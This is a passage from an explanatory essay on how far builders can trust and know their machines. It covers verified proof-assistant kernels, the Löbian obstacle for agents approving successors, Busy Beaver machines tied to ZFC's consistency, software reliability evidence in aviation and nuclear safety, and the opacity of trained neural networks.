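- He kept the whole logic and gave the verifying system an extra axiom, which supplies a much larger universe of sets. The strengthened HOL Light proved that ordinary HOL Light was consistent.

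Neither result would fully satisfy a sceptic. Someone who doubts the axiom of infinity learns nothing about it from the first, and the second relies on an axiom stronger than anything it justifies. But both versions use the same rules of inference, and mistakes are more likely in the rules than in the axiom. For example, it is true that "for every number x there is a number y different from x", but a badly stated rule might let someone put y in place of x and infer that there is a number y different from y. A mistake like this would make the proof fail in either version, so Harrison's check is good evidence that the kernel's rules don't contain one.

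Harrison's model left out the rules for introducing definitions, and it was a description of the program rather than the program itself. Ramana Kumar and colleagues added definitions in 2014 and produced a verified implementation in CakeML. In 2022, Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues presented Candle, a version of HOL Light verified down to its machine code. They showed that every theorem Candle prints is true, assuming that a large enough universe of sets exists. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues did something similar for the core of Coq in 2020, using Coq. They assumed that every computation in Coq's language finishes, which Coq couldn't have proved because it implies that Coq's logic is consistent.

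All these projects leave an assumption that the system under test can't prove. But users now have far less to take on trust, because they have to trust only a principle that mathematicians have examined for decades instead of thousands of lines of code.

### A successor that uses the same system

A related problem arises if a machine has to decide whether to trust another machine's reasoning. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff considered an agent that wants to build its own successor. The obstacle in their title comes from a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. Let T be a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". Löb's theorem is:

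If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

The statement □φ → φ means that if T proves φ, then φ is true. People who trust T believe this for every φ, but T can prove it only for each φ that it can already prove.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and let U be T with "φ is false" as an extra axiom. Then U proves that T doesn't prove φ. But if U were inconsistent, T would prove φ, since deriving a contradiction from "φ is false" proves φ. U contains enough arithmetic to reproduce this reasoning, so U proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, U is therefore inconsistent, so T proves φ.

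Suppose an agent reasons in T and performs an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule. Let S(a) mean "action a is safe".

1. By examining the successor's program, the agent can prove that the successor performs a only if T proves S(a).
2. Before it builds the successor, the agent has to prove that the successor performs a only if S(a) is true.
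3. To get from the first statement to the second, it needs □S(a) → S(a).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for actions that T already proves to be safe.

So the agent can't approve the successor by arguing that whatever T proves is true. It would have to prove in advance that each action the successor might take is safe, which is the work it meant to leave to the successor. The agent can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself, so the difficulty doesn't depend on the successor being cleverer or different.

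The agent could give the successor a weaker system. If the agent reasons in T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses T alone. That successor can then approve only something weaker than T. An agent that starts with a hundred such principles, each covering the system below it, can have a hundred generations of successors before the principles run out. Harrison could likewise either weaken the system he verified or strengthen the one that verified it, but he needed to do so only once.

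Alternatively, the successor could submit each of its proofs for checking, as a supplier does with proof-carrying code. The agent can accept a proof in T once it has checked the steps, without relying on a general principle about what T proves. But the agent then has to be present for every decision, so the successor can act only as fast as the agent can check.

Jared Davis's 2009 proof assistant, Milawa, shows how far engineers can get without the missing principle. Milawa starts with a very simple checker and replaces it with a series of more powerful ones. Before each replacement, it proves that every statement the new checker accepts has a proof in the original system. This is a claim about which proofs exist, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent Milawa from proving it. A user who trusts the original checker can therefore trust the last one as much. But the reasons for trusting the original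 have to come from outside Milawa.

A third possibility is to prove something about the successor that doesn't depend on whether its conclusions are true, as with lift updates that can't change the door rules. This is the best option when the requirement is simple. It doesn't help if the successor's whole purpose is to work out which actions are safe.

The obstacle also applies only to agents that insist on proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem doesn't stop agents that reason with probabilities from approving their successors. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would approve them, but Demski and colleagues sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would. Such an agent gives up the guarantee that every successor it approves is safe, and its trust is only as good as its probabilities.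 Engineers who trust a proof assistant are in much the same position.

### A machine that looks for a contradiction

A machine can be built to search through all the proofs in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and halt only if it finds a contradiction. This is an extreme case of knowing what a machine is for. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever, but ZFC can't prove that the machine never halts, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

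Yedidia and Aaronson's machine of 2016 needed 7,910 states, and people have been competing to find smaller ones ever since. A Turing machine's state tells it, along with the symbol it is reading, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. The machines in the competition use two symbols, so one with 215 states has a table of 430 entries. That is the smallest so far, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, which dates it to 21 October 2026. The main steps were:

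| States | Date | Found by | Known machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,910 | May 2016 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson | no |
| 748 | May 2016 | Stefan O'Rear | no |
| 745 | July 2023 | Johannes Riebel | no |
| 432 | August 2025 | Andrew J. Wade | no |
| 254 | October 2026 | Mira, using ChatGPT | yes |
| 215 | October 2026 | Vladimir Reshetnikov | yes |

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) reports a machine with only 25 states that halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is false. The machine's builders verified the construction in the proof assistant Lean.

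The title of that paper refers to BB(n), the largest number of steps that a machine with n states can take before halting if it starts on a blank tape. If ZFC could prove the value of BB(215), it could also prove that the 215-state machine runs forever, by showing that the machine hasn't halted after that many steps. So if ZFC is consistent, it can't prove the value of BB(215), even though the number has a definite value. ZFC can prove the value of BB(5), which is 47,176,870. Aaronson has conjectured that it can't prove the value of BB(20).

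The link between the table and the axioms takes some work to establish. Wade's 432-state machine, for instance, contains neither the axiom of choice nor the axiom of regularity, which rules out sets that are members of themselves. In letters to the computer scientist William Gasarch, Ligocki and House discussed whether it tests ZFC at all. Matthew House explained that it does:

1. Take any statement about sets and restrict it to sets that can be built up in stages from the empty set.
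2. The system without regularity can prove the restricted version of every axiom of ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice.
3. So anyone who found a contradiction in ZF could translate it, line by line, into a contradiction in the system without regularity.
4. A similar translation, using a narrower collection of sets that Gödel defined, turns any contradiction in ZFC into one in ZF.

The machine therefore halts if and only if ZFC is inconsistent, "assuming it has no bugs", as House put it. Shawn Ligocki warned that all the machines down to 432 states could contain small mistakes, because the constructions are very technical and he knew of nobody who had formally verified them. A mistake could easily make a machine run forever for a trivial reason, such as moving right without end, and nobody watching could distinguish it from a correct machine that runs forever because ZFC is consistent.

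The proofs about the later machines, written in Rocq with help from AI systems, remove most of this worry. BusyBeaverWiki notes that Rocq is a stronger system than ZF, so accepting a Rocq proof could mean trusting more than ZF. But proving that a table carries out a certain search shouldn't need that extra strength. House says that a system far weaker than ZF can prove that ZFC is consistent if and only if Wade's reduced system is.

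### Where the confidence comes from

Let R mean "the machine runs forever". Somebody who knows what the machine does can establish

R ⇔ ZFC is consistent.

She then has exactly as much reason to expect the machine to run forever as to believe that ZFC is consistent. Most mathematicians would say that this reason is strong. They have used the axioms for about a century without finding a contradiction, and the axioms seem true if we think of sets as built up in stages.

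The equivalence comes from the construction, and without it she could learn almost nothing from the table. Watching the machine run wouldn't make up for the loss. If it tried a billion proofs a second, in order of length, it would need about 40 trillion years just for those of 100 bits, or about twelve characters of text. Mathematicians were more likely to notice a contradiction in ZFC, because they were looking in far more promising places.

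But the construction doesn't support the belief that ZFC is consistent. House has described a 493-state machine that uses the same construction to test ZFC with an added axiom about very large infinite sets. A mathematician who accepts ZFC but has doubts about this axiom would be less sure that House's machine runs forever than that the ZFC machine does, even if she understood both perfectly. Yedidia and Aaronson's result about their original machine similarly assumed the consistency of a system stronger than ZFC, as Aaronson recalls in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*.

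In 1893 the logician Gottlob Frege published axioms from which he meant to derive arithmetic. Suppose someone had built a machine to search for a contradiction in them and halt if it found one. The builder could have explained what every part of the machine was for, Frege could have explained why he had chosen each axiom, and both would have expected the machine to run forever. But in June 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to Frege with a contradiction, so the machine would eventually have halted. Frege had made the system without knowing it was inconsistent, which counts against Vico's view that people know mathematics perfectly because they make it.

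The builder's confidence therefore comes only partly from the construction. She knows from it what the machine's behaviour depends on, and she gets the rest of her confidence from whatever supports the axioms. The same is true of the lift controller with four rules, where what remains is a check that takes a minute, and of the Goldbach program, where what remains is an unsolved problem. I think it is more accurate to say that she has a maker's knowledge of a conditional than that she lacks a maker's knowledge of what her machine will do. A proof about the lift controller also gives her knowledge of a conditional, because it assumes that the relay and the chip work.

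### Knowing which machine one is

In a remark that Hao Wang published in 1974, Gödel allowed that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it by experience. But he said they could not prove that it was equivalent, or even that it produced only correct theorems about whole numbers.

The philosopher Paul Benacerraf reached a similar conclusion in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967). He was replying to John Lucas, who had argued that Gödel's theorems show that minds are not machines. A simplified version of Benacerraf's reasoning runs as follows:

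1. Suppose that a certain machine M lists exactly the statements that I can prove, and that I can prove this.
2. I can also prove that whatever I prove is true, so I can prove that M is consistent.
3. M lists everything I can prove, so M lists the statement that M is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent M can't list that statement.

Lucas would infer that I am not a machine. Benacerraf pointed out that I may be one and be unable to know which one. I could even have built the machine M and know its whole program, but I couldn't prove that its theorems are the same as mine.

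The second step is easy to doubt, because people make mistakes and few could prove that they don't. *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (Charlesworth, 2014) presents a result that doesn't need agents to be infallible. It concerns an agent A and software S that answers questions about whether programs halt. If A can correctly deduce certain facts about the correctness of S, then A can also correctly deduce that S lacks A's ability to settle such questions. A settles at least one of these questions by proof, and S doesn't settle that one correctly.

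To deduce a statement here means to prove it in a suitable formal system, so being right is not enough. Charlesworth's example is a program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. In 1637 Fermat would have correctly said that the program never halts, but he published no proof. Andrew Wiles showed in 1995 that he could deduce that it never halts. Charlesworth assumes that the formal system proves only truths, but an agent that uses it can still assert any number of falsehoods without proof.

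If A and S are the same, the theorem implies that A can't make these deductions about itself, because it would have to settle a question that it fails to settle. Charlesworth argues that this limit applies to people as well as AI, given a further thesis from the computer scientist Donald Knuth.

The theorem is less discouraging for a builder when S is her software rather than herself. If she can deduce that the software's answers are correct, she can also answer a question that the software can't. But the theorem requires only one such question, and the software may still do better than she does on every question people want answered.

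Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, make trust part of the theorem. They consider systems that may answer "don't know", and define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim.
- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system reasons at human level if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

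They prove that no system has all three. For a system A that judges whether programs always stop, they construct a program G. It receives a program P and a record T of a run of A, and does the following:

1. Check whether T is a genuine record of A examining P and concluding that P always stops.
2. If it isn't, stop.
3. If it is, run P on the pair (P, T) and return a different answer from P's.

If A is accurate, P stops whenever G runs it, so G always stops. Suppose A could conclude that G always stops, and that T is the record. Given the pair (G, T), G would run itself on the same pair and return a different answer from its own, which is impossible. So A can never conclude that G always stops. But people who trust A can prove that G always stops in a few lines, because they assume A is accurate.

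Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to other properties of programs, including some relevant to safety, and to systems that give well-calibrated probabilities. They say that, unlike Lucas, they are not trying to show that people can do something no AI can. A second program that assumed A was accurate could give the same short proof about G. That assumption is the people's extra premise, and if it is wrong, their proof establishes nothing.

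The definition of human-level reasoning is also very strict, since failing on G alone disqualifies a system. An engineer who wants a checker for lift controllers loses nothing if it answers "don't know" about G. The theorem also leaves open the possibility that a system is accurate and reasons at human level but nobody is in a position to assume its accuracy, which is close to what Gödel described.

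## Development records and tests as evidence of reliability

Most engineers have a record of reviews, tests and earlier products that worked well, but no proof that their software is safe. The lift engineer may want to use this record to support a precise claim, such as that the controller will fail less than once in a given number of hours.

### Three billion hours without a failure

The best-known claim of this kind comes from aviation. Regulators want any failure that could destroy an aircraft to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the combined lifetime of all aircraft of that type. Engineers usually take this to mean fewer than one failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain the figure with a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in all. If each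 aircraft has ten systems, each system can fail catastrophically in ten ways, and each of those hundred failures has a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the fleet can expect about one catastrophic failure in its lifetime.

Suppose a team tries to show by testing alone that its software is this reliable. If the software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is

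e^(−λT).

The team wants 95 per cent confidence, so software with a rate of 10⁻⁹ or worse should have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. That requires

e^(−T/10⁹) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ 10⁹ × ln 20 ≈ 3 × 10⁹ hours,

which is about 340,000 years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the test would take 34 years. The calculation also makes several assumptions:

- The failure rate stays the same throughout.
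- The test inputs turn up as often as they will in service.
- Someone notices every failure.
- Nobody changes the software.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered an even stricter requirement, a probability of failure of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, the first failure would take on average more than a million years to appear with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They added that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

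Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of at least t more is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

An observer who has seen software run for some time without failing should give it an even chance of lasting that long again. To have even odds of 10⁹ hours without a failure, she must already have seen 10⁹ failure-free hours.

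Fixing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the wait much. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so each later repair takes longer and improves the software less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from six experimental programs and estimated that finding just the last fault that had to be removed to reach the required failure rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

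Testing works much better for less demanding claims. A reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something goes wrong, so engineers state its reliability per demand. About 30,000 realistic demands without a failure support a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands, with 95 per cent confidence. Computers can simulate demands far faster than they occur. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) pointed out that faster testing makes other doubts more important, such as whether the program that checks each result is trustworthy.

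Years of service can also count as testing under strict conditions. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains that the software must be exactly the same version and its future inputs must closely resemble its past ones. A small change in use can cause a large change in behaviour, as the reuse of Ariane 4's software on Ariane 5 showed.

### Grading the work by the severity of failure

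The aviation industry has agreed on activities for finding and removing design mistakes in software, and regulators don't ask software teams for three billion hours of testing. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* says the industry took this approach because engineers can calculate how often a system will fail from worn-out parts, but have no agreed way to do so for design mistakes. The activities are set out in a standard called DO-178, whose current version, DO-178C, dates from 2011.

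The standard has five levels. Engineers choose one by working out the worst effect that a failure of the software could have on the aircraft. The level then determines how many objectives the developers have to meet, according to Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
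| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect | 0 |

Many objectives concern links between documents, so that an inspector can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Others concern how thorough the tests are. At level A, the tests must show that every condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a controller starts the motor only if somebody has called the lift and the doors are locked. The engineer needs three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the call, and one with only the locked doors. If she had left the door condition out of the code, she would find out in the second test, because the motor would start with the doors unlocked.

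The European regulator, EASA, accepts DO-178C as one way to comply with its rules (*AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*), but an applicant may propose another method that gives an equivalent level of safety.

The standard lists what to do without explaining why doing it should make an aircraft safe. In a project called Explicate '78, NASA researchers tried to write out the missing argument for the FAA, the US aviation regulator. They had to reconstruct it decades after the first version of the standard, which suggests that the industry had relied heavily on shared judgement.

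### Does the record show anything about the product?

Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators were demanding a very low failure rate and then accepting evidence that couldn't establish it. They asked how much a method's past success tells us about the next product. Suppose that n projects have used the method, that all n products were reliable enough, and that we began with no opinion about the method. If the projects are independent and equally likely to succeed, the probability that the next one succeeds is

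(n + 1) / (n + 2).

After ten successes out of ten, the probability that the next product meets its target is 11/12, which leaves about an 8 per cent chance that it falls short. The real chance of falling short is probably higher, since new projects differ from old ones in ways nobody knows how to measure. Counting a past product as a success also requires knowing that it met its target, and for a target of 10⁻⁹ this is the same problem as showing that the new product will meet it.

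Defenders of the standard can point out that software rarely causes airliner crashes. Littlewood and Rushby note that Airbus flight controls had flown an enormous number of hours with apparently no critical failure in the parts that use several differently built programs. They think this experience supports using software built to the standard's higher levels where failures must be extremely rare. But Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* quotes a British regulatory official who admitted that nobody could fully verify that the Airbus A320's software was free of errors.

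The flight record is good evidence that aviation's methods as a whole work well. It is weaker evidence for the standard, because airliners also have trained pilots, backup equipment and thorough accident investigations. The record also includes serious failures. In 2008 an Airbus A330 off Australia pitched down suddenly and injured more than 100 people, because its method for discarding false sensor readings was poor. In 2018 and 2019 two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, after software called MCAS responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. MCAS met its requirements. Grading the work by severity only helps if the severity is judged correctly, and Boeing had classed an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic".

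Little data links development activities to results. Some comes from a British military study of the software in the C-130J transport plane, which Peter Amey described in 2002. Analysts examined code that had already passed certification and found safety-critical errors even at level A, the strictest level. They found no statistically significant difference in errors between levels A and B. The programming language mattered much more. Code in Ada had about a tenth as many errors as code in C, and code in SPARK, a restricted form of Ada that suits proofs, had about a tenth as many as the Ada code. Amey's company developed SPARK, so he had an interest in the result.

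The comparison of levels is less damaging than it looks. Levels A and B have almost the same objectives, so a study could easily miss a real difference between them. The study also counted errors in the code, but passengers care about how often the software fails in flight. If a third of the faults in a program each cause a failure once in 5,000 years, removing them all will hardly change how often the program fails.

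In 2007 a committee of the US National Academies, chaired by the computer scientist Daniel Jackson, published *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?* The committee wanted developers to state exactly what they claim about a product and give evidence for it, instead of only showing that they had followed a prescribed process. It still considered a rigorous process essential, because without one the evidence may not apply to the product. For example, the lift engineer's tests are weak evidence if nobody knows whether the version in the machine room is the one she tested.

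Four years later, Littlewood and Strigini complained that the evidence was still missing. For instance, nobody was systematically recording how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. They also wrote that some practitioners wanted better practices and thought it a waste of time to put probabilities on design faults, while others argued that since nobody can demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹, regulators were right to certify aircraft without such a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the dispute is about which practices leave fewer accidents, so neither side can avoid probabilities. Ashmore (2014) adds in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that a team that could measure reliability but only follows a standard can miss chances to reduce risk.

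### The probability that there is no fault

Littlewood and Strigini also argued that people had been using the development record to support the wrong claim. Reviewers and testers try to find and remove faults. If they do this well, we have some reason to think that no faults remain, but no comparable reason to think that some remain and will cause trouble less than once in a billion hours.

Littlewood and Rushby developed this idea. They call software perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. Perfection is different from correctness, because a program can match its specification and still cause an accident if the specification is wrong. Let p be the probability that the software is imperfect, and f the probability that it fails on a given demand if it is imperfect. Then

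P(failure on a demand) = p × f ≤ p.

Estimating the probability that software is perfect is useful for systems with long lives. Suppose a fleet of aircraft will run some software for a total of 10⁹ hours. If the software fails at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the chance of at least one failure is about 63 per cent. If instead there is a 99 per cent chance that the software is perfect, the chance of any failure is at most 1 per cent, even if the fleet flies for ten times as long.

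Littlewood and Rushby suggest treating a finished program as a random choice from all the programs that the same kind of team, using the same methods, might have produced for the task. This makes it meaningful to give the program a probability of being perfect, even though it either is perfect or isn't. That probability depends on how the makers worked, so their record is relevant evidence.

### Two channels

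The idea is most useful for systems with a backup. Littlewood and Rushby's main example is Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England. Its primary protection system runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim the code had no faults. The secondary system is much simpler and doesn't depend on software. Either system can shut down the reactor. Similarly, a lift might have a complicated controller and a separate, simple circuit that cuts the motor's power whenever a door is open.

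A complicated channel and a simple one can fail together more often than multiplying their failure rates would suggest, because some demands are harder than others for both. Suppose that a tenth of demands are hard, and that each channel fails on 1 per cent of those and never on the rest. Each channel then fails on one demand in a thousand overall, and multiplying those rates gives a joint failure on one demand in a million. But even if their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵, which is ten times as often. Experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task have also found more joint failures than multiplication predicts.

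Littlewood and Rushby avoid the problem by using the probability that B is imperfect. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand and p_B the probability that B is imperfect. They reason as follows:

1. If A works, or if B is perfect, the system doesn't fail. So it fails only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B always fails when A does. The probability that the system fails is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
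3. B's perfection doesn't vary from one demand to the next. If we already know p_A and p_B, learning that A has failed on this demand tells us nothing more about whether B is perfect.
4. The two events are therefore independent, given p_A and p_B, and we can multiply:

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

If A fails on one demand in a thousand and B has one chance in a thousand of being imperfect, the system has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given demand. This holds even if the demands A fails on are also hard for B, because the calculation already assumes that an imperfect B fails on all of them.

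In practice nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and doubts about one may affect the other. If A fails in testing, an assessor may start to wonder whether the developers misunderstood what the whole system was for, in which case B could be wrong as well. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for faults common to both channels, and assume that the system always fails if there is one. The bound becomes

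C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B,

where p_A and p_B are now the assessor's best estimates, assuming there is no common fault. British nuclear assessors have a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵, below which they don't accept claims about common faults. With C = 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ for each of the other two, the result is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Nearly all of this comes from C, so improving either channel would hardly help. It is also about a hundred times higher than the 10⁻⁷ that, according to Littlewood and Strigini, Sizewell B's protection system needed.

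An incident in February 2005 shows why assessors worry about common faults. An Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system put whichever it judged healthier in charge. That computer worked out the right commands but couldn't send them. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but its warnings took effect only if both computers had failed. The designers' mistaken idea of a healthy computer had disabled both the pumping and the alarm.

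A second channel can also shut the system down when nothing is wrong. This is a nuisance in a lift but dangerous in some other systems.

### Where the second number could come from

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that assessors could reasonably put the probability of imperfection between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ for a very simple channel. The assessors would start with an initial opinion and revise it using the reviews, the tests and perhaps a formal proof. They would also consider how much of the channel the proof covered and whether the tools that checked it were sound. Any failure in testing shows that the channel is imperfect, and Littlewood and Rushby say that the developers then have to replace all of it.

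Alternatively, a company that has built many simple channels in the same way can estimate p_B from the share that turned out to have faults. But the same arithmetic that makes testing for 10⁻⁹ infeasible applies here on a smaller scale. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one channel in a thousand is imperfect, the company needs about 3,000 comparable channels without a known fault. Even then, a channel that has never failed may contain a fault that nobody has triggered.

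Critics doubt the number because it rests on judgement. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities, and that they "really have little idea" what values assessors would choose. In 1993, Strigini and Littlewood wrote that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that no such problems yet existed. I think the critics are right about the precise values. Nobody's records can support a figure of 10⁻⁴ for a single piece of software. But the verified compilers and protocols that researchers have tested hard have done well, which makes 10⁻² much easier to defend. If the first channel is good, even 10⁻² reduces the risk a great deal.

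### Combining prior belief with failure-free running

An engineer usually has both a construction record and some hours of trouble-free running. Researchers have recently tried to combine the two without letting her assume more than she can justify. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, use conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only the beliefs for which she has good evidence. The method then calculates the worst result that any complete set of beliefs consistent with those statements would give.

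Lorenzo Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo studied the simplest version in 2013. The assessor gives a probability q that the software has no fault and says nothing about how often it fails if it does have one. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of t more is at least the smallest value, over all failure rates λ, of

(q + (1 − q)e^(−λ(t₀ + t))) / (q + (1 − q)e^(−λt₀)).

The least favourable λ is a moderate one. If it were very high, the software would probably have failed already, and if it were very low, the software would probably survive the next t hours anyway. With q = 0.9, the formula gives these guarantees:

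| Further running, compared with the past | Chance of no failure, with no prior opinion | Chance of no failure, with q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 50% | at least 97.4% |
| 10 times as long | 9% | at least 92.7% |
| 100 times as long | 1% | at least 90.5% |

The assessor's prior belief makes a very large difference to the guarantee, and so do the hours of running, at least for a while. Over much longer periods the guarantee falls back towards 90 per cent, the assessor's initial level of confidence, because the method has to allow for a fault so rare that the hours of running had almost no chance of revealing it.

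The guarantee no longer holds after a single failure, because the failure shows that the software isn't perfect and the assessor has said nothing about how imperfect software behaves. In the worst case, it fails on almost every demand. Salako and Muhammad show that the assessor can avoid this by stating further beliefs in advance, for instance that even if the software has faults, it very probably fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000.

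Salako and Muhammad also calculated how much more testing a cautious assessor needs. An assessor who starts out thinking every failure probability equally likely needs 4,602 successful demands to be 99 per cent confident about the next 46. In one of their examples, a more cautious assessor, who accepts only the probabilities that this belief gives to three ranges of failure probability, needs 46,861. If the software fails once, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. All these figures assume that one demand's outcome doesn't affect the next, and they cite earlier work showing that even small departures from this assumption can matter.

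For the most demanding requirements, they acknowledge that the result depends heavily on the initial beliefs. If the engineer has tested her controller for a thousand hours and wants to estimate its reliability over the next billion, nearly all of her confidence has to come from how she built it.

Other researchers are working on how to form such beliefs from many separate pieces of evidence. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* and companion work use subjective logic, which represents an opinion about a claim as degrees of belief, disbelief and uncertainty that add up to 1.

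For example, someone who is fairly confident about an assumption might give it 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) describes how to revise such opinions with evidence from the system while it runs. In the worked example in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026), lowering confidence in a single assumption lowers confidence in the main claim. Some uncertainty about that claim remains even when the assessor is fully confident in every piece of evidence, because she is not certain how strongly the evidence supports it. The lift engineer may be certain that two colleagues read every line of her controller, but she still has to estimate how often two careful readers both miss a fault.

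## Systems that are trained rather than written

Someone who reviews the lift controller can point to any line and ask the engineer what it is for. This doesn't work for a trained system, because an optimisation procedure set its parameters from data and nobody wrote them for a purpose. Suppose the manufacturer wants the doors to wait longer for passengers who need more time. Nobody knows a good rule for recognising these passengers, so the engineer's team trains a neural network on camera recordings. A neural network is a long calculation, mostly multiplications and additions, and its parameters are the numbers it multiplies by and adds.

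The team chooses the architecture (which steps the network carries out, and in what order), the data, and an objective, which is usually to make a measure of error called the loss as small as possible. It also chooses an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. The simplest optimiser repeats

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ is the list of parameters, L is the loss, ∇L(θ) gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases, and η is a small step size. When training ends, the team can print out every parameter. But they don't know which procedure the parameters carry out.

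In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They had chosen the architecture and the data, and could read every parameter, but they needed a long analysis to find out how the network calculated the answer. It had learned a method based on trigonometry, which nobody had specified. It converted each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113, for a few whole numbers k. It then combined these values and favoured the answer c that made cos(w(a + b − c)) largest. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the correct remainder.

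### Record, parameters and missing reasons

The engineer's "I built it" could mean that she knew the record, the design or the reasons. Developers can have a better record of a trained system than of most written programs, since they can keep every training example and save copies of the parameters during training. They also have the whole design, because the architecture and parameters together are the program's text.

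The team that trains a system mostly doesn't know why its parameters have the values they do. If a reviewer asks why a certain parameter is 0.37, the team can say only that the optimiser lowered the loss by moving it there, and it would give the same answer about every other parameter. In Floridi's terms, the team has a maker's knowledge of its own choices, but it has to inspect the machine to learn the parameters, as Bob had to look at the chessboard.

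The builders of some learning programs can interpret what the program has learned. Samuel's draughts program adjusted the weights it gave to features of a position, such as control of the centre of the board. Samuel had defined those features himself, so he could say what each weight meant even though the program had set its value.

Turing's 1950 paper, in which he wrote that machines often surprised him, also discussed learning machines. He expected that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", but might still predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, he thought people aimed for a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

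In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, quotes his colleague Chris Olah's remark that current AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the conditions for training but don't determine the exact structure that results. Amodei concludes that developers can't meaningfully predict harmful behaviour that comes from mechanisms they don't understand, and so they struggle to rule it out.

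Turing's remark shows why the conclusion needs more support. A teacher can predict a good deal of a system's behaviour without knowing what happens inside it, just as a gardener who plants a tomato seed can be sure of not getting a cucumber. The important question is whether developers can predict harmful behaviour.

Researchers in a field called interpretability can also recover some of the missing reasons afterwards. In one of Amodei's examples, they asked a language model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They traced how an internal signal for Dallas triggered one for Texas, which together with "capital" triggered one for Austin. Anthropic had found more than 30 million such signals, called features, in a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more.

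### What the makers can predict

Developers can predict one result of training very accurately. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters that has read D pieces of text, each about a word long or shorter:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

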